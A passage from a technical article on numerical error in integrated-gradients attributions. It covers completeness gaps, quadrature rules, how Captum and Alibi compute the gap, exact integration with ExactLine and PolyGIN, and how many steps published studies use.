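Plotting the output along the path would not reveal these errors either. On the path x₁ = x₂, so the output equals α and its plot is a straight line for every value of s.

These functions are artificial, but ReLU networks also produce partial cancellation. Suppose a unit switches on somewhere along the path. Let wᵢ be the rate at which feature i changes the unit's input, and let c be the rate at which the unit's output changes F. The integrand for feature i then jumps by c·wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). The quadrature rule usually gives slightly too much or too little weight to the part of the path after the jump. Call the excess κ. It is the same for every feature, because they all share the same positions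 and weights. The unit therefore adds κ·c·wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) to the error of feature i, and it adds this to the gap:

κ·c·Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

The sum in this expression is the rate at which the unit's input changes along the path. If large positive and negative terms in the sum nearly cancel, the unit adds little to the gap even though it causes large errors in individual attributions.

For F = ReLU(10x₁ − 9x₂ − 0.5), again on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the unit's input is α − 0.5. The unit switches on halfway, so the exact attributions are 5 and −4.5. The right rule with five steps has three points after the switch, so it gives that half of the path a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5 and produces attributions of 6 and −5.4. The errors are 1 and −0.9, but they mostly cancel when summed, so the gap is only 0.1.

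In a network with many units, errors at different kinks can also cancel. Methods that make the attributions add up by construction have a zero gap at any number of steps, so a zero gap is not evidence that these methods are accurate.

### Absolute and relative gaps

The gap is in the same units as the output, so its size means little on its own. In Captum's tutorial, the ReLU function with input (5, 2) has a gap of 0.0057 and an output that changes by 2 between baseline and input, so its relative gap is 0.28%. A small softmax classifier with 40 input features has a gap about 41 times smaller, 0.00014, but its attributions add up to only about −0.063, so its relative gap is almost the same, at 0.22%.

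The classifier also shows a weakness of the relative gap. The absolute values of its 40 attributions add up to about 0.71, eleven times the output difference, because the positive and negative attributions largely cancel. As the output difference approaches zero, the relative gap grows without limit, even if the attributions are no less accurate. If the input and baseline have exactly the same output, the relative gap is undefined. For a single input, dividing |δ| by the sum of the absolute attributions avoids most of the problem.

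Averages of relative gaps over many inputs are especially sensitive to small output differences. Suppose two inputs each have a gap of 0.01, but their output differences are 1 and 0.001. Their relative gaps are 1% and 1,000%, with a mean of about 500%. *Causal Integrated Gradients* avoids this by dividing the total of the absolute gaps by the total of the absolute output differences, a measure that forecasters call the weighted absolute percentage error. In the example, it is 0.02/1.001, or about 2%. For two biological datasets in which output differences near zero are more common, the paper reports only absolute gaps. Inputs with large output differences dominate the weighted measure, so a large relative gap on another input can be missed.

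Gaps for logits are not comparable to gaps for probabilities. Zhang and colleagues measured a mean gap of 0.411 for a logit, which was about 5% of the output difference. The same gap for a probability would be at least 41% of the output difference, because a probability cannot change by more than 1.

Converting both to relative gaps does not solve the problem, because the logit and the probability have different integrands. In the earlier two-class example with logit difference 100(x − 0.1), ten left steps leave no gap for the logit difference but a relative gap of 150% for the probability.

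### How Captum and Alibi compute the gap

Captum returns the gap only if the user asks for it. After calculating the attributions, Captum runs the network again on the baseline and the input, without gradients, and selects the target output from each. It then calculates a signed gap for each example by adding up the attributions, across all input tensors if there are several, and subtracting the output difference.

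Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients* uses the same formula, but Alibi computes the gap on every call and stores it with the explanation. Neither library divides the gap by the output difference or compares it with a threshold.

Captum's reference page accurately describes the gap as the difference between the "total approximated and true integrated gradients". PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the page for installing Captum, less precisely describes the absolute gap as an approximation error for each input sample and suggests using more steps if the error is large. A reader could easily mistake a small gap for confirmation of every attribution in the sample, rather than only of their total.

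If a user sets `multiply_by_inputs` to False, the number Captum reports does not measure the completeness gap. Captum then returns each feature's average gradient without multiplying it by the feature's change from the baseline, but still subtracts the output difference from the sum of these averages. For F(x) = 3x with baseline 0 and input 2, the average gradient is 3 and the output difference is 6, so Captum reports −3 however many steps it uses.

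### Gaps that more steps will not remove

Adding steps helps only if the completeness gap comes from the quadrature rule. Some other causes distort the output difference but leave the attributions correct.

Rounding sets a lower limit on the gap one can expect to measure. Captum's introductory example prints gaps of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ and −4.8 × 10⁻⁷ for attributions that add up to about −3.15 and −5.42. Each gap equals, in magnitude, the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near the corresponding sum.

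This limit is much higher in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that saves memory in large models. It keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the numbers it can represent between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Suppose a logit is 19.70 at the baseline and 20.30 at the input, a difference of 0.60. Bfloat16 rounds these to 19.75 and 20.25, a difference of 0.50. Even if the attributions add up to exactly 0.60, the gap is 0.10, or 20% of the computed output difference.

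Rounding also affects the path positions. For a feature that goes from 0 to 1, the bfloat16 values between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart. A rule with 1,000 equal steps has about 500 positions in that range, which round to fewer than 130 distinct values. Running the network in 32-bit arithmetic largely removes both problems.

Dropout, a training technique that switches off random units on every pass, can leave a gap even when the attribution is correct. Suppose F(x) = 2x, the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and dropout randomly changes the output to 4x or 0 with equal probability. As the number of steps grows, the average gradient approaches 2, which gives the correct attribution. But the model's output for the input is computed in a single pass, which returns either 4 or 0, so the gap settles near −2 or +2. Captum's example puts the model in evaluation mode first, which turns dropout off. If the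 gap changes when the same calculation runs twice, dropout or some other source of randomness is probably still on.

A gap also persists if the attributions and the output difference refer to different outputs. According to Captum's *FAQ*, the target setting selects a single number from the model's output for each example. Captum uses the same target throughout when it calculates the gap, but someone calculating it by hand might take the highest class probability at both the baseline and the input. Suppose the probability of "cat" rises from 0.05 at the baseline to 0.90 at the input, but another class has the highest baseline probability, 0.30. The attributions for "cat" add up to 0.85, but the highest probability rises by 0.60, leaving a gap of 0.25.

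Alibi's code appears to contain a similar mismatch for classifiers with a single output, such as the probability of the positive class. When the target is 1, the code keeps the sign of the gradients but reverses the sign of both outputs before subtracting them. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the attributions add up to about 0.8 but the code's output difference is −0.8, so the reported gap is about 1.6 regardless of the number of steps. When the target is 0, the code reverses the gradients but not the outputs, which gives a gap of about −1.6.

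Finally, the attributions may not cover every input that changes. Captum lets users pass extra arguments to a model, and these receive no attribution. Suppose F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₂, with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₂ passed as an extra argument. Captum keeps x₂ at 1 at both ends of the path, so the output difference is F(1, 1) − F(0, 1) = 1. This equals the attribution of x₁, so the gap is zero. A user who compares that attribution with F(1, 1) − F(0, 0) = 3 finds a gap of −2, because the contribution of x₂ is missing.

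Captum recommends wrapping such a model so that all its inputs move along the path and receive attributions. Reusing a layer in a network can cause a similar gap, because Captum generally attributes only to the layer's last use.

### A gap with two numerical sources

The completeness gap in *Causal Integrated Gradients* shrinks with more integration steps, but it comes from two approximations. The method distributes credit along a known causal graph, for example from a gene to the genes it regulates. It splits each feature's value into a part predicted from the feature's causes and a remainder, and it needs the rate at which the remainder changes along the path.

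Ordinary integrated gradients doesn't have this problem, because each feature changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The causal method estimates the remainder's rate of change by dividing the difference between its values at two neighbouring positions by the step width. This finite difference adds its own error to that of the Riemann sum.

With 100 steps on synthetic data, the weighted relative gap was between 0.14% and 0.20% for the causal method and below 10⁻⁷ for ordinary integrated gradients. The model was a linear regression with a constant gradient, so the ordinary method had no quadrature error and its gap came only from rounding. Doubling the number of steps roughly halved the causal method's gap. Both of that method's sources of error shrink at that rate, and the paper acknowledges that the experiment does not show which one dominates.

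The linear model's gradient is constant, so the finite differences in a feature's direct contribution add up to the exact total change of the remainder. The measured gap must therefore come from the indirect contributions, which pass from a cause through the features it affects. For a nonlinear model, one could separate the two sources by shrinking the finite-difference spacing while keeping the Riemann sum positions fixed.

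On gene-expression data from cells treated with interferon-β, the median absolute gap was 0.068 for the causal method and 0.003 for the ordinary one. According to the paper, the remainder on real data also includes the fitting error of the model that predicts each gene from its causes, which may vary unevenly along the path. The paper's results depend only on how the attributions rank the features, and it describes gaps of this size as unlikely to affect them. The size of the gap isn't enough to show this, because errors that cancel in the sum could still reorder features with similar attributions. A small gap also isn't evidence for the causal model, since completeness holds even if that model is wrong.

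### Doubling the number of steps

A more direct check on individual attributions is to calculate them with m steps and again with 2m, then compare them feature by feature. On the first counterexample, F = x₁ + x₁(x₁ − x₂), the left rule gives (1, 0) with one step, (1.25, −0.25) with two and (1.375, −0.375) with four. The gap is zero every time, but the attributions are still approaching their exact values of 1.5 and −0.5.

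The size of the change also estimates the remaining error. If the error is proportional to 1/m, doubling the number of steps from m to 2m halves it, so the change equals the remaining error. In the counterexample, going from two steps to four changes each attribution by 0.125, and the remaining error is also 0.125. If the error is proportional to 1/m², doubling the steps reduces it to a quarter, so the remaining error is about a third of the change.

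A useful report gives the gap together with the largest or mean absolute change, relative to the typical size of an attribution. The largest change matters most to anyone quoting individual attributions. The mean is less sensitive to a single odd feature, but a few large errors among 150,000 small ones may barely affect it.

The check can take no more computation than a single run with 2m steps. When the number of steps doubles, the left, right and trapezoid rules reuse all their earlier positions, so software that keeps the gradients can produce both results from one run. Captum returns only finished attributions, but averaging its left and midpoint results with m steps gives the left result with 2m. Gauss–Legendre uses a new set of positions for each number of steps, so the check takes 3m gradients with that rule.

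Step doubling can also miss errors. In the earlier example F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with input 3, the exact attribution is 1, but the left rule gives 1.20 with both five and ten steps. The completeness gap of 0.20 reveals this error, as does another doubling, which gives 1.05. Doubling also doesn't reveal a wrongly selected target, because the attributions then converge to the correct values for the wrong output.

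Both checks can fail together. This happens with the earlier function F = x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)s(x₁) when s is the derivative of sigmoid(2000(x − 0.105)), a narrow spike with an area of 1. The exact attributions are 2 and −1. The left rule gives about 1.002 and −0.002 with both 50 and 100 steps, because the spike lies between sampled positions each time. The gap is zero and the attributions appear to have converged, but each is off by almost 1.

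Trying another rule or a third step count makes such a failure less likely. The midpoint rule with 100 steps has a sample at 0.105 and gives 6 and −5. These values are even less accurate, but they clearly differ from the left rule's. But unless the gradient's rate of change is bounded, no finite set of samples can rule out a spike between them.

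## Exact integrals as a test of the approximations

The weights of a piecewise-linear network determine every position on the path where the gradient jumps, so they can be used to rule out a hidden spike between samples. In 2019, Sotoudeh and Thakur used their ExactLine algorithm, which computes these positions, to measure how far the usual approximations were from the true attributions.

### Kinks in one layer

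ExactLine works through the network one layer at a time, starting with the straight line from baseline to input. Fully connected and convolutional layers turn a straight line into another straight line, so they create no kinks. Neither does batch normalisation, which in a trained network only rescales and shifts each value by fixed amounts.

A ReLU layer creates a kink wherever one of its units switches on or off. Suppose a unit's input is q at the start of the line and r at the end. At path position α it is q + α(r − q), which equals zero at

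α = −q/(r − q)

Sotoudeh and Thakur call this number a crossing ratio. If it lies between 0 and 1, the unit switches at that position. Otherwise the unit stays on or off along the whole line. Finding every kink in the layer, in order, therefore takes one division per unit and a sort.

Their example is a toy network that assesses loan applicants. From a person's age in years and income in thousands of dollars, it computes two numbers:

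approval score = ReLU(−1.7 × age + income + 3)

premium = ReLU(2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3)

The path runs from a 20-year-old earning $30,000 to a 30-year-old earning $50,000. The approval unit's input rises from −1 to 2, so its crossing ratio is 1/3. The premium unit's input falls from 4 to −2, so its crossing ratio is 2/3. These two crossings divide the path into three segments, and the network is exactly linear on each.

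The calculation is slightly different for a max-pooling layer, which passes on the largest value in a small window and so creates a kink where a different value becomes the largest. All the values change linearly along the line, so a single division again gives the position at which any two are equal. ExactLine starts with the largest value at the beginning of the line, finds the first value to overtake it, and repeats this from there until the end of the line.

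### Kinks in later layers

After the first ReLU layer, the line is a chain of straight pieces. ExactLine treats each piece as a new line, finds the crossing ratios of the next layer's units on it, and converts them into positions on the original path. All the earlier layers are linear on that piece, so a point two thirds of the way along it is also two thirds of the way along the matching segment of the path.

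Suppose the loan network had a second layer with one unit, ReLU(approval score − premium). The difference goes from −4 to −2 on the first segment and from 1 to 2 on the last, so the unit does not change state on either segment. On the middle segment the difference goes from −2 to 1, so the crossing ratio is 2/3. That segment runs from α = 1/3 to α = 2/3, so the new kink is at α = 5/9, and the path now has four segments.

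The number of segments can grow very quickly with depth, with an upper bound proportional to dˡ for l ReLU layers of d units each. But most units in a trained network never switch on or off along a given path, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that ExactLine often takes only seconds on networks with over 60,000 units.

### One gradient per segment

The gradient is the same everywhere on a segment, so one evaluation is enough. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *SyReNN*, a paper on the software that implements ExactLine, take the gradient at the midpoint. If the segment boundaries are α₀ = 0, α₁, …, α_K = 1, the exact attribution is

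IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × Σₖ (αₖ − αₖ₋₁) × (∂F/∂xᵢ at the midpoint of segment k)

This is a quadrature rule with positions and weights fitted to one network and one path.

In the two-layer loan network, the gradient with respect to age and income is (0, 0) up to α = 5/9, then (−3.7, 2.3) up to 2/3, and (−1.7, 1) for the rest of the path. The last two segments have lengths 1/9 and 1/3. Age changes by 10 and income by 20, so the attributions are

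age: 10 × (−3.7/9 − 1.7/3) ≈ −9.78

income: 20 × (2.3/9 + 1/3) ≈ 11.78

The exact attributions add up to 2, which is the change in the output. The left rule with ten steps gives −8.80 and 10.60, so each attribution is 10% too small in magnitude.

ExactLine has to cut the path at every switch, even where the output does not bend. Take F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − ½) − ReLU(x₂ − ½) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The output is 0 along the whole path, but the gradient jumps from (0, 0) to (1, −1) halfway, so the exact attributions are ½ and −½. Merging the two segments because the output is straight across both would give the wrong attributions. The formal definition of ExactLine's output would allow this merger, since it requires only that the network be linear along each segment. In an appendix, Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that for ReLU networks the crossing-ratio calculation meets the stronger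 requirement that the gradient be constant on each segment.

The integrals are exact apart from rounding. Floating-point arithmetic slightly displaces each boundary, which changes an attribution by the displacement times the height of the jump.

### The error at step counts chosen by completeness

Sotoudeh and Thakur computed exact attributions for three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, so each input has 3,072 features. They then approximated the attributions as a careful user would have at the time, using the left rule with enough samples for the attributions to add up approximately to the output difference. The table gives the mean relative error of these approximations and, from a second experiment, the number of samples each rule needs to come within 5% of the exact attributions.

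| Network | Error at count chosen by completeness | Samples for 5% error: left | Right | Trapezoid | Samples for exact result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.95% | 136.74 | 139.40 | 91.67 | 2,582.74 |
| Medium | 24.05% | 150.31 | 147.59 | 91.57 | 3,578.89 |
| Big | 45.34% | 269.43 | 278.20 | 222.79 | 14,064.65 |

Errors of 25–45% are large for attributions that had passed the recommended check. They could have arisen because per-feature errors cancel in the sum, or because the check was lax. Sotoudeh and Thakur write the completeness condition with an "≈" sign and give no tolerance in the paper or its appendices. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how much attribution error to expect when the relative gap is, say, 1% or 5%.

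The table allows a rough estimate of the step counts chosen with the completeness check. For the small network, the error was 24.95% at the chosen count and 5% at about 137 steps. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of steps, the chosen count was about 27. The same calculation gives about 31 for the medium network and 30 for the big one. These estimates combine averages over different sets of images, so the true counts could be quite different, but they suggest that the check was often satisfied near the bottom of the usual range of 20 to 300 steps.

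Using the left rule instead of the original paper's right rule probably made little difference on average, because the two rules needed almost the same number of samples to reach 5%.

### Samples needed for 5% error

To find these sample counts, Sotoudeh and Thakur increased the number of samples until the result was within 5% of the exact attributions. They encountered "lucky guess" situations in which, for example, five samples gave a very accurate result but four or six gave a very poor one. This can happen when a step boundary falls almost exactly on an important kink, or when errors at several kinks cancel. So they accepted a count only if the error also stayed within 5% with up to five more samples.

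This precaution matters for anyone who tunes the step count by watching only the completeness gap. Stopping at the first step count with a small gap can also select one whose gap is small by chance while its attributions are still inaccurate, and the user can't detect this without exact attributions.

The averages leave out every case that needed more than 1,000 samples, so they understate how many samples a typical batch of images needs. If one image in twenty needed more than 1,000, the small network's average for the left rule would be at least 180 instead of 137. In the slides for their conference talk, Sotoudeh and Thakur say that about 100 to 300 samples are usually needed.

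The trapezoid rule needed, on average, 33% fewer samples than the left rule on the small network, 39% fewer on the medium one and 17% fewer on the big one. Sotoudeh and Thakur report an average saving per image of 20–40%. These savings are smaller than the 50% or so that one might expect from the trapezoid rule's worst-case error on a jump, which is half the left rule's. But switching to the trapezoid rule only requires changing the weights and computing at most one more gradient.

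For all three networks, the trapezoid rule was less accurate than the left or right rule on some images. With the same number of steps, its result is the average of theirs, so its error can't exceed the larger of their two errors, but it can exceed the smaller. For a single jump, this happens whenever the jump lies within a quarter of a step of a sampled position. One of the one-sided rules is then nearly exact, and averaging it with the other increases the error.

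Sotoudeh and Thakur recommended the trapezoid rule for general use. They state in the SyReNN paper that their findings led the official implementation of integrated gradients to switch to it.

They also recommended computing exact attributions where feasible, and otherwise using ExactLine on a set of test images before deployment to find how many samples the network needs. On a desktop processor, the software took 20.8 seconds to find the segments on 100 paths through the small network, 183.3 seconds for the medium one and 615.5 seconds for the big one, or between 0.2 and 6.2 seconds per path. These times don't include computing the gradients. An exact attribution for the big network requires about 14,000 gradients, 52 times as many as the left rule needs for 5% error.

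### Networks that ExactLine cannot handle

ExactLine requires the gradient to be constant between a finite number of kinks along the path. The slope of a smooth activation function such as tanh or GELU changes continuously, so cutting the path into more segments never makes the gradient constant on any of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur left tanh to future work and suggested enclosing it between linear functions, which would give bounds on the attributions rather than exact values.

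Layer normalisation causes a different problem because, unlike batch normalisation in a trained network, it divides a layer's values by their standard deviation for the current input. Even if the values are linear in α, their standard deviation is the square root of a quadratic, so the quotient is generally not linear.

Transformer networks use attention to combine information from different words or image patches. Attention multiplies activations by one another and puts some of the products through a softmax. The product of two linear functions is quadratic, so the method would fail on attention even without the softmax.

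These exclusions matter more now than when the work came out. In 2021, the SyReNN paper stated that nearly all the leading image classifiers bundled with PyTorch were piecewise-linear. Most language models and many newer image classifiers are transformers, which are not piecewise-linear.

ExactLine is also hard to use on large networks. On those for ImageNet, a standard collection of full-size photographs, it took over an hour because of very large max-pooling layers. Storing the activations at thousands of segment boundaries often required hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so the software divides the path into parts and processes them separately.

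The 25–45% result dates from 2019 and covers only three small classifiers of tiny images, so it does not estimate the error for a current transformer.

A sum over many equally spaced samples could probably have revealed the errors that Sotoudeh and Thakur found, though they write that there would be no way to notice them without ExactLine. An exact attribution for the small network takes about 2,600 gradients on average. If the left rule's error keeps falling as 1/m, the same number of equally spaced samples would reduce it to about 0.3%, which is accurate enough to expose an error of 25%. Such a sum lacks the guarantee that comes with knowing every kink, but it needs no special software and can serve as a reference for networks with attention or smooth activations.

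### Networks designed for exact integration

The other way to get an exact integral is to choose an architecture that allows one. Feng and colleagues did this with PolyGIN, the polynomial graph network described earlier. PolyGIN is a modified version of a standard model, the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN).

In each block of a GIN, every node adds its neighbours' vectors to a multiple of its own, and the result passes through learned linear maps with nonlinear functions between them. The additions and linear maps leave the polynomial degree unchanged. Ordinary normalisation layers divide by a quantity computed from the data, which would make the output non-polynomial, so PolyGIN multiplies by learned constants instead. Only the activation, z + θz², raises the degree.

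Two such activations in a row, with θ = 1 and a single input, are enough to show the effect. The first turns x into x + x², and the second turns that into

F(x) = (x + x²) + (x + x²)² = x + 2x² + 2x³ + x⁴

With baseline 0 and input 1, the integrand is 1 + 4α + 6α² + 4α³, and the exact attribution is 6. Two-point Gauss–Legendre quadrature is exact for polynomials up to degree 3, so it also gives 6, the average of the integrand's values at the two nodes, 2.151 and 9.849. With two steps, the midpoint rule gives 5.75 and the left rule gives 3.

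The four-block network in the experiments needs eight gradients, compared with the thousands that ExactLine needed for its convolutional networks. Feng and colleagues also tried ordinary integrated gradients, the trapezoid rule and Simpson's rule, which fits parabolas to the samples. The completeness gaps of these methods shrank gradually and were still visible with few evaluations, whereas the Gauss–Legendre gap fell to rounding error at eight points.

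However, the network has to be polynomial from the start, which may affect how well it predicts. Feng and colleagues trained each model ten times on five benchmarks: a synthetic graph (BA-Shapes), three sets of molecules (BBBP, BACE and Mutagenicity) and a set of sentences turned into graphs (Graph-SST2). The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation.

| Benchmark | GIN accuracy (%) | PolyGIN accuracy (%) | GIN epochs | PolyGIN epochs |
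|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 97.29 ± 0.77 | 96.43 ± 0.71 | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| BBBP | 89.90 ± 1.09 | 89.85 ± 0.81 | 500 | 1,000 |
| BACE | 83.62 ± 1.19 | 84.34 ± 1.86 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Graph-SST2 | 90.95 ± 0.20 | 90.23 ± 0.17 | 20 | 20 |
| Mutagenicity | 81.78 ± 0.40 | 80.98 ± 0.61 | 100 | 800 |

The accuracy differences on BBBP and BACE are within the noise. On the other three benchmarks, PolyGIN's accuracy is 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points lower than GIN's. With ten runs each, these drops are more than twice their standard errors, so they are probably real. PolyGIN also trained for more epochs (passes through the training data) on three of the five benchmarks, including eight times as many on Mutagenicity. The two models have almost the same number of parameters, so model size doesn't explain these results.

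Depth is also a practical limit. Repeated squaring can make the values inside the network very large, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their scaling constants do not guarantee stability in deep networks. They used only a moderate number of blocks.

They also tested whether exact integration produces better explanations. In one test, they scrambled the features of the nodes with the highest attributions and measured how far the predicted probability fell. In another, they kept only those nodes intact and measured how much of the prediction remained. On the same PolyGIN models, ordinary numerical integrated gradients with 50 points scored almost the same as the exact method. The numerical error at 50 points was evidently too small to change the top-ranked nodes enough to affect these tests. For these networks, the practical gain from exact integration was that it needed eight gradients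 instead of 50.

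## How many steps are needed

Few networks allow exact integration, so most people choose the number of steps without knowing the exact attributions. They usually follow a sentence in the original 2017 paper.

### The advice to use 20 to 300 steps

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that "somewhere between 20 and 300 steps are enough to approximate the integral (within 5%)". They advised developers to check that the attributions approximately add up to the output difference, and to increase the number of steps if they do not.

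Each feature has its own integral, but the recommended check covers only the sum of the integrals. The 5% is therefore best read as a limit on the relative gap, not on the error of each attribution. Sotoudeh and Thakur later found much larger attribution errors in runs that had passed a check of this kind.

The sentence is based on practical experience, not an experiment. The paper doesn't say which networks or how many inputs that experience covered, and one of its own applications goes outside the range. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system built from LSTM units, an older design that reads text one word at a time, because the network is "highly nonlinear".

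A 5% gap can be too large when the attributions of interest are small. In the molecule example in "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", atom pairs without a bond contribute −3% of the prediction score. An error of 5% of the score would be larger than that contribution and could reverse its sign.

Later papers have treated the range as a convention. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) uses 20 to 1,000 steps for transformers and notes that the right number depends largely on the application. Its formula sums N + 1 gradients but weights each by 1/N, the miscount described earlier. With 20 steps, that mistake alone produces a 5% gap on a linear model, equal to the whole tolerance.

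*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses 200 steps for ordinary integrated gradients on every dataset and classifier, and for most of the related methods it compares. These methods therefore require similar amounts of computation, but their numerical accuracy may differ.

### AlexNet and the 300-step reference

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, measured how the attributions themselves change with the number of steps. Using AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier, and the ImageNet validation images, they computed attributions with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 steps, and measured the mean absolute difference from attributions with 300 steps. They judged 128 steps sufficient and used that number in their experiments.

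They chose 300 as the reference because it is the upper end of the 2017 range. But the 300-step attributions have errors of their own, and a comparison can't detect any error that both results share. Suppose the error of an attribution is c/m for some constant c. The difference between the results with m steps and with M steps is then

c/m − c/M = (c/m) × (1 − m/M)

If the error is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of steps, the difference between an m-step result and a 300-step reference is 57% of the true error at 128 steps and only 15% at 256 steps. This difference must approach zero as m approaches 300, even if the 300-step result is poor. With a reference that has ten times as many steps as the result under test, the difference would be 90% of the true error. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the errors of a ReLU network such as AlexNet fluctuate with m.

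### Measurements on recent networks

In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) tried nine step counts from 100 to 1,500 on language models. They used versions of Falcon, Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 100 questions from each of three reasoning datasets. The baseline was the embedding of the token that marks the end of a text.

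The paper uses 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral because the completeness gap changed little beyond that point. Qwen's gap varied more and shrank more slowly, so the paper uses 1,000 steps for that model. It plots the gap, but its text gives no values, units or tolerance, so "reasonable convergence" can't be converted into a percentage. The method attributes each answer token separately, so a three-token answer takes 1,500 gradients at 500 steps.

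In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) attributed a measure of uncertainty, a number between 0 and 1, for classifiers built on language models. In a numerical check with a classifier based on SmolLM3-3B, they required a mean absolute gap of at most 0.01 and a maximum of 0.05. They also compared the attributions at two step counts, requiring the straight-line distance between the two attribution vectors to be at most 10% of the length of one of them and their cosine similarity to be at least 0.99.

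For one question, Achara and colleagues averaged the attributions from 128 baselines, each of them another prompt. They used 512 points for 123 baselines and 2,048 for the other five, so a single explanation took more than 73,000 gradients. They checked the gap for each baseline before averaging, so that positive and negative gaps could not cancel. The mean gap was 0.004 and the largest was 0.025.

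Other networks need far fewer steps. *GNN-VIEW*, the tool for inspecting Earth-system models, uses four by default. On the 50 forecasts with the largest errors, four steps left a median relative gap of 4%. Some gaps exceeded 5%, so the paper recommends eight steps for users with a graphics processor. In its hurricane example, four steps left gaps of 0.6% for temperature and 1.2% for precipitation, and 64 steps reduced them to about 0.01%.

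The paper also reports a step-doubling test, in which attributions with m and 2m steps were well correlated from m = 4 onwards. Correlation is unaffected by a common scale factor, so it would be perfect even if every attribution at four steps were 10% smaller than at eight. The completeness gap can reveal such an error. The paper treats the 64-step attributions as ground truth because their gap is so small, but agreement between successive step counts is better evidence that the individual values are accurate.

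Liu and colleagues, who split the output difference among routes through a network, found a gap below 1% with eight steps. Eight would have been enough judging by the gap alone, but they used 64 and supported that choice by comparing the largest individual contributions with a 512-step reference on 1,012 images.

Some papers measure how the number of steps affects a final result instead of the attributions. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) describes a detector for texts altered to fool a classifier, and tests integrated gradients as a way to find the important words. Going from 10 to 100 steps raised the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.803 to 0.839, with the largest gain between 25 and 50 steps. It also increased processing time from 0.043 to 0.296 seconds per text.

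*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) applies the method to a language model with only seven steps. Its main result is an average difference in how similar attributions are, and the paper recalculates this with every smaller number of steps:

| Steps | Difference in similarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.18 |
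| 4 | 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.36 |

Someone who stopped because two and three steps agreed would have reported 0.10, but comparing two steps with four would have revealed the problem. The values from four steps onwards support the claim that there is a difference, but they don't show that individual attributions are accurate. Testing with 14 or 28 steps would make the estimate more convincing.

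### What determines the number

An earlier section bounded the error of the left and right rules by V/m, where V is the total size of the integrand's rises and falls along the path. Let V refer to the integrand summed over all features, D to the output difference and τ to the largest acceptable relative gap. The left and right rules are then certain to meet the tolerance if

m ≥ V/(τ|D|)

The midpoint and trapezoid rules need half as many steps for the same guarantee. V is usually unknown, so the formula rarely gives a usable number, but it shows how network and path properties affect m. A single feature's integrand can have a much larger V than the sum of all the features' integrands, in which case its attribution needs more steps.

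**Distance and saturation.** In the one-variable network F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and an input d greater than 1, the output rises to 1 over the first 1/d of the path and then stays there. The integrand is d before the kink and 0 after it, so V = d and D = 1. A 5% tolerance requires 20d steps, which is 40 for an input of 2 and 200 for an input of 10. Both inputs have the same output, but a larger share of the points on the longer path fall where the function is flat.

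Achara and colleagues' data are consistent with an effect of distance. The median gap was 0.643 with a baseline of all-zero embeddings and 0.014 with a baseline prompt that matched the input at all but a few token positions. These figures come from four examples and from Expected Gradients, a variant that picks path positions at random. The two baselines also lie in different directions from the input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

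*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that in language models, gradients near the baseline are large and dominate the integral. Equally spaced points are inefficient for such a path because most of them fall where the gradients contribute little.

One possible reason for needing many steps is normalisation, which in many language models divides a vector by the typical size of its entries. A version for a single number is F(x) = x/√(x² + 0.000001), where the small constant prevents division by zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, F(x) reaches 0.99 before x reaches 0.01. The exact attribution is almost 1, but with 100 steps the right-endpoint rule gives 0.012 and the left-endpoint rule gives 10.01. With 1,000 steps, the right-endpoint rule still gives only 0.51. Real networks are usually less extreme, partly because skip connections also carry values past the normalisation layers.

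A skip connection can also reduce the number of steps needed. The weather model in *GNN-VIEW* copies the previous value of the target variable directly to the output. Any correctly weighted rule integrates this linear part exactly, so the copied value adds to the output difference but not to the gap. This probably helps explain why four steps are often enough for this model, though the paper doesn't test it.

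On a smooth network with small enough steps, halving the tolerance takes twice as many steps with the left or right rule but only about 1.4 times as many with the midpoint or trapezoid rule.

A ReLU network needs only one gradient if the path starts at zero and the network has no bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its values. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive number scales every unit's input by the same number, so no unit switches on or off along the path, and the gradient is constant after α = 0. Hesse and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50. With the biases removed, the one-gradient attributions differed from numerical integrated gradients by an average of 1.2%, 0.4% and 0.0%, respectively. With the biases kept, the differences were between 79% and 98%. Removing the biases lowered top-five accuracy, the share of images whose correct label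 is among the five highest-scoring, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

Multiplying the output by a constant scales V and D by the same factor, so the relative gap stays the same. Attributing a probability instead of a logit can require many more steps, as in the earlier steep-sigmoid example. A small output difference can also require many more steps, because D is in the denominator.

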